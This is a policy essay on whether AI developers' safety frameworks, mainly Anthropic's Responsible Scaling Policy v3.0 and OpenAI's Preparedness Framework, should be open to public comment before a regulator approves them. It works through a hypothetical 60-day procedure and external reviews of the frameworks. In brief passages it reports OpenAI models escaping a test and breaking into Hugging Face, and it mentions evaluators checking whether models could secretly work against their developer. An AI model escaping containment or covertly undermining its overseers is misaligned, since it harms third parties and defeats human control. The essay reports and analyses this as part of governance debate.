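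Scholars disagree about how much harm this does. *Good Cause for Goodness’ Sake* argues that requirements added by the courts have crippled notice and comment over the past 50 years. Jason and Susan Yackee tested whether procedure has badly slowed rulemaking and found in 2010 that it didn't seem to stop agencies from issuing many rules fairly quickly.

Comments can also make a lawsuit more likely to succeed. According to a guide by Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), comments can point out weaknesses in an agency's reasoning to people who might sue, although mass form letters generally don't help. A decision normally stays in force during a lawsuit unless a court suspends it, but the lawsuit can leave people uncertain for years, as the dispute over the Options Clearing Corporation's capital plan did.

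Agencies that want to move faster sometimes skip the comment stage. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025), a Union of Concerned Scientists report, counted roughly 600 final rules from six federal science agencies in the first six months of Trump's second term, 182 of them issued without taking comments first. Agencies may do this for good cause, but the report accuses the administration of evading the requirement in many cases.

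In 2012 GAO found that agencies that skipped public comment for good cause often asked for comments after issuing the rule. An AI regulator could also take comments afterward when a developer urgently needs to strengthen a safeguard. The law could make the change expire after a few months unless the regulator has answered the comments by then.

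## Testing a comment stage on two framework revisions of 2026

Anthropic replaced its safety framework in February 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own. Neither company had to show the public a draft. A law requiring 60 days for comments and answers would have delayed little that was urgent for either company, provided that stronger safeguards could take effect at once. Before Anthropic dropped promises from its framework, outsiders could have questioned the change. But comments on the text wouldn't have caught the mistake that preceded OpenAI's rewrite, and a developer could avoid the comment period by moving its promises into other documents.

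### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on February 24, and it took effect the same day. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Holden Karnofsky led the work. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect. Its announcement of version 3.0 doesn't mention a public draft, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the company saw a draft.

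The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 drops this commitment. Williams and Freund point out that it was never absolute. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception to cover a competitor about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

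Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company can't keep the overall risk low by itself. If it stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends.

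Instead of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments".

Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought that a company should admit its limits rather than maintain a commitment it wouldn't honour, and that no other developer explained its decisions in as structured a way. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

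They also found two gaps that a regulator could have asked Anthropic to fill. It is unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't meet even the commitments that remain in its policy. And Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explaining why.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, while still deciding whether Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A month earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, although OpenAI had revised it in April 2025. OpenAI said in its announcement that it intended to "involve external organizations" as its approach developed, but it didn't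 name them, give a date or mention a public draft.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework by the start of December. When it confirmed on September 1 that Astra was at the Critical level, it still linked to the 2025 version. Its practices have changed faster than that document. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough), a safety review before a model enters each new stage, and training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI could change any of these practices by publishing another blog post.

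The existing text also needs clarifying. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at the Critical level. In August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security requirements. That may well be all the framework was meant to require, but Fortune and OpenAI seem to read the rule differently, so a commenter could usefully ask OpenAI which reading is right.

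Discussion of OpenAI's 2025 revision started after publication. OpenAI had previously promised not to release a model above "medium" risk. Under the new text, it would consider releasing even a model at the Critical level if a rival had already released a similar one. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes split safety experts, some of whom praised the company for publishing an update at all. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader thought the High threshold for cyber ability was vague and couldn't tell how much evidence OpenAI would require to show that its safeguards worked, but OpenAI had no duty to answer.

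OpenAI, like Anthropic, keeps a separate document for legal compliance, so the public could comment on the less important text here too. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets California and EU law, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

### What outsiders found in twelve frameworks

Outsiders can find a lot just by reading these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written by six researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI and published in December 2025, compares twelve developers' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers judged each framework on 65 criteria and gave a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 judgements.

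Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. These scores may be due as much to the youth of the field as to the companies themselves. Nuclear regulators, by comparison, have had decades to work out what a good safety plan contains. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices.

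The researchers found the same weaknesses in most of the frameworks:

- All twelve developers scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.
- Most scored close to zero for committing to look for dangers that nobody had yet identified.
- Most used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development, and it wasn't clear who had the final say.
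- Some had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

A regulator could ask a developer about each of these findings before approving its framework. The study is less useful for judging whether a threshold is set at the right level, because the researchers checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. They also warn that a company may not do what its framework promises. The scores are for Anthropic's policy before version 3.0, so they don't show whether the rewrite improved it.

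Outsiders had made one of these criticisms long before. When only Anthropic and OpenAI had published full frameworks, the Federation of American Scientists told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Scaling AI Safely* that Anthropic hadn't defined a "substantial increase" in the risk of misuse. In version 3.0, Anthropic still sets its threshold for chemical and biological weapons at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. There may be no better wording yet, but nobody had to explain that to the Federation, because it had sent its comments to NIST, which wasn't deciding Anthropic's policy.

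### The revisions under a 60-day procedure

Suppose a law required a regulator to approve frameworks by the following procedure, which is invented for this test and doesn't come from any bill or company. The developer publishes its proposed text, marked up to show the changes, and explains its reasons. Anyone can comment for 30 days. The regulator then has 30 days to answer the significant comments and decide. Changes that tighten safeguards take effect on publication. If a change loosens them, the old text remains in force until the regulator approves the new one.

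A change counts as loosening if it could let the company train, use or release a model that the old text would have held back. If the effect is unclear, the change waits. The main changes in Anthropic's version 3.0 would divide like this:

| Change | When it could take effect |
|---|---|
| Regular Risk Reports | At once |
| A new category for sabotage by AI systems | At once |
| A promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar | At once |
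| No more promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards | After approval |
| Security against theft by governments becomes a recommendation for the whole industry | After approval |
| The lower of two thresholds for automated AI research disappears | After approval |
| Radiological and nuclear risks disappear | After approval |
| "Strong arguments" for safety replace fixed lists of future safeguards | After approval, because the effect is unclear |

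Anthropic might object to this division because it presented the new reports and the weaker promises as parts of one policy. Under this procedure, it would have to start publishing the reports while the old promise still applied. That seems fair for 60 days, since Anthropic could withdraw the whole proposal if the regulator refused the parts the company wanted most.

OpenAI's dates have to be partly imaginary because it hasn't published its new text. The second column assumes that it had a complete draft ready on the day it announced the rewrite:

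| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Publication; tighter safeguards take effect | February 24 | August 18 |
| Comments close | March 26 | September 17 |
| Answers and decision; looser rules can take effect | April 25 | October 17 |

The wait would have done Anthropic very little harm. The company kept its existing safeguards, and it wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, hadn't yet arisen. The delay would have mattered if one of its models had reached the old, lower threshold for automated research before April 25. Anthropic would then have had to keep its promise to make a full case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

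Any sensible comment procedure would have let OpenAI make its urgent changes immediately rather than wait until October. OpenAI said on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had concluded only the night before that Astra might be at the Critical level. From that day it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, and released Astra on September 3. Both dates fall within the hypothetical comment period, but neither step would have been delayed if it complied with the 2025 framework. If OpenAI had needed looser rules to release Astra, the procedure would have delayed the release by 44 days, to October 17.

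Sorting changes would sometimes be difficult. Tighter safeguards can also do harm, such as by interrupting legitimate security research, so the public should be able to comment on them after they take effect. A loosening can be urgent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI gives network defenders a "potentially temporary advantage" over attackers. If OpenAI wanted to give more defenders access to Astra's cyber tools during a wave of attacks, 60 days could be far too long to wait. The regulator could approve that kind of change provisionally, for named users and a few weeks at a time.

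### Sixty days and the pace of development

Anthropic has changed its policy too often for a 60-day procedure to run smoothly. The contents page of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives these dates:

| Version | Took effect | Days since the last version | End of a 60-day procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | 37 | June 1 |
| 3.2 | April 29 | 27 | June 28 |
| 3.3 | May 26 | 27 | July 25 |
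| 3.4 | July 8 | 43 | September 6 |

If every version had loosened something, three would have been open for comment or awaiting a decision in the last days of May, and commenters could hardly have known which text to criticise. Some of these changes may have been corrections or improvements, which wouldn't have needed to wait. For the rest, the regulator could accept proposals to loosen a framework only once a quarter, as long as it had a way to handle emergencies. Anthropic would have to plan its changes more carefully, but this shouldn't slow its research much.

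Models arrive almost as quickly. By November 18, 76 days after Astra's release, OpenAI was already holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. A 60-day procedure for every model would be a serious obstacle, but a developer doesn't usually need to rewrite its framework for each release. A framework that it has to loosen for every new model doesn't restrain it much.

Both companies have recently accepted delays of a similar length. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest run on hold for longer. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei's proposed waiting period would last 60 to 90 days. These delays gave the companies time to work on safety. A comment period would mostly take up the time of the regulator and outsiders, and a company could work on safety during the same weeks.

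Thirty days is also about as long as a careful reader needs. Anthropic asks the outside experts who review its Risk Reports to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report. Williams and Freund changed their minds about version 3.0 after studying it more closely, and three weeks after its release they added more to their article about the promise to match competitors' safeguards. In a one-week comment period, they might have submitted only their first reaction.

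### What to publish, summarise or keep for vetted reviewers

Secrecy is less of a problem for the framework than for the evidence behind it. Anthropic published the text of version 3.0 openly and allows for redactions mainly in its roadmap and Risk Reports. A regulator could divide the material like this:

| Treatment | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Thresholds, conditions for holding back a model, who decides, and every change from the last version | Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a model that could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one |
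| Publish a summary | How the company tests its models, the results, and how its safeguards work | OpenAI's aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, without the signals that trigger it |
| Vetted reviewers only | Working attacks, ways around safeguards, exact test questions and unreleased models | A successful method of getting a model to explain how to make a pathogen |

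Companies already give some outsiders the third kind of access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team will examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems to check whether a model could secretly work against OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how much the missing material matters.

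Under the agreement, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi argues that the agreement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. A law could set these terms for every developer, so that companies wouldn't negotiate the conditions of their own inspections.

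Anthropic has a good test for when a summary hides too much. It considers a Risk Report "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. But such a report must get an outside review only if it also covers an extremely capable model, and Anthropic makes both judgements itself. A regulator could apply the same test to the documents that support any framework. If the public version failed, the developer would have to publish more, or vetted reviewers would have to report on what it left out.

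### Arguments for a comment stage

The best evidence for a comment stage is that outsiders have already found real problems without one. SaferAI, the Federation of American Scientists, and Williams and Freund all identified undefined terms or missing explanations in published frameworks. None of them argues for a comment stage specifically, but their work shows that a regulator would get more than form letters, at least while only a few organisations have to read a few documents.

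A comment stage would also make it harder for a company to weaken its promises quietly. The SaferAI researchers argue that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weaker commitment. Anthropic's website offers marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but lists none for version 3.0, the biggest change, perhaps because the company thought a comparison of two such different texts would be unreadable. Perhaps a better example is the exception that Anthropic widened in a footnote of its second version, changing what its most famous promise meant. A regulator that had to publish every loosening with a reason would have drawn attention to that change.

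The companies have also partly conceded the argument about legitimacy. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recently proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, and that the company said society should set those limits. Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that outside bodies should probably decide which developers have made an adequate case for safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, in a post quoted by Common Dreams, says he thinks the company's lobbying instead pushes towards "as little oversight from democratically accountable bodies as possible".

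This argument is strongest for decisions about values, such as how to weigh benefits against risks. The FRONTIER Act would leave that decision to verifiers, while under version 3.0 Anthropic makes it for its own models and explains it.

### Arguments against it

The most serious objection to a comment stage is that developers would write vaguer frameworks. If loosening a precise promise takes 60 days and a public argument, a company has a good reason not to make the promise. California already adds to this pressure because it can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, and a promise that a company "may consider" pausing is easy to keep.

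A company could also put its real commitments outside its framework. Anthropic can revise the goals in its roadmap without changing its policy, and OpenAI has described many of its newest safeguards only in blog posts. A law could partly address this by defining the framework as any document the company uses to decide whether a model is safe enough, whatever its title. It would also need a general standard requiring measurable thresholds, so the regulator could reject a vague text. Without those two provisions, a comment stage could easily make frameworks worse.

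Organised interests might also dominate the process. Other developers would have had a strong motive to support Anthropic's weaker promises in February, since approval for one company would make it easier for the rest to ask for the same. The general public would not have been organised in this way, though a group like SaferAI could have given the regulator a detailed opposing view. The regulator could reduce the imbalance by paying a few independent groups to review each proposal to weaken a framework.

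Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raised a more basic objection to Amodei's proposals in November. They argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model might pose in future, so government review could lead to "safety-washing or regulatory capture", with companies carrying on dangerously after being approved. The Federation of American Scientists had similarly warned that companies' own frameworks could make regulation look less necessary.

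The break-in at Hugging Face supports the doubts about public comment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A member of the public reading the 2025 framework might have asked which models OpenAI monitored, but nobody outside the company could have known that it had misjudged this one. If a regulator had approved the framework after a long public consultation, people might have trusted OpenAI more than they should have.

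This is more a reason to be modest about what approval means than a reason to avoid public comment. The regulator could say plainly that it had approved a set of rules and hadn't certified any model as safe. Approval helps protect California's utilities from the cost of wildfires, but the law could also ensure that it didn't protect AI developers from lawsuits.

### Three alternatives

Public comment on the general standard alone would be much cheaper, because the regulator would hold one consultation instead of one for each company. It also fits Anthropic's argument best. If the company dropped its promise because its rivals hadn't made the same one, a rule for all of them would solve the problem, whereas making only Anthropic keep the promise would leave it at a disadvantage.

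Researchers could raise several problems in a consultation on such a standard. OpenAI wants to base its proposed limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Pachocki admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because those figures depend on its internal code. But researchers would have no chance in the consultation to ask why one company had removed a risk from its own framework, unless the standard listed every risk that a framework had to cover.

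An expert panel would be better at deciding what to conclude when a model passes the easy biology tests and the harder evidence is ambiguous, the question that troubled Anthropic most. Its members could see the confidential results and question the scientists who produced them. Independent members would probably be harder to find than they are for the FDA, especially if they also had to meet Anthropic's conditions for its own reviewers, who must understand how tests can mislead and must not depend entirely on AI developers for income. A panel would also be a poor substitute for the public in judging how much risk is acceptable, but it could explain the choices clearly enough for others to comment on them.

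Review after adoption is roughly what happens now, except that nobody currently has to reply to criticism. It causes no delay, and critics can point to what went wrong instead of guessing what might. OpenAI's policy paper favours a similar approach to AI law, with basic safeguards now and stronger rules as governments learn from experience. Review after adoption would have worked well for OpenAI's emergency measures in August, which the company needed to adopt at once and could correct later.

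Public comment after a framework takes effect works badly for a loosened threshold, because the company can use it straight away. By the time Williams and Freund updated their article in March, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had been in force for three weeks. Anthropic has revised the policy at least four times since then, and it is unclear whether any of those changes answered their criticisms. A duty to respond would at least have required Anthropic or its regulator to say whether the company would still pause if it couldn't keep its remaining commitments.
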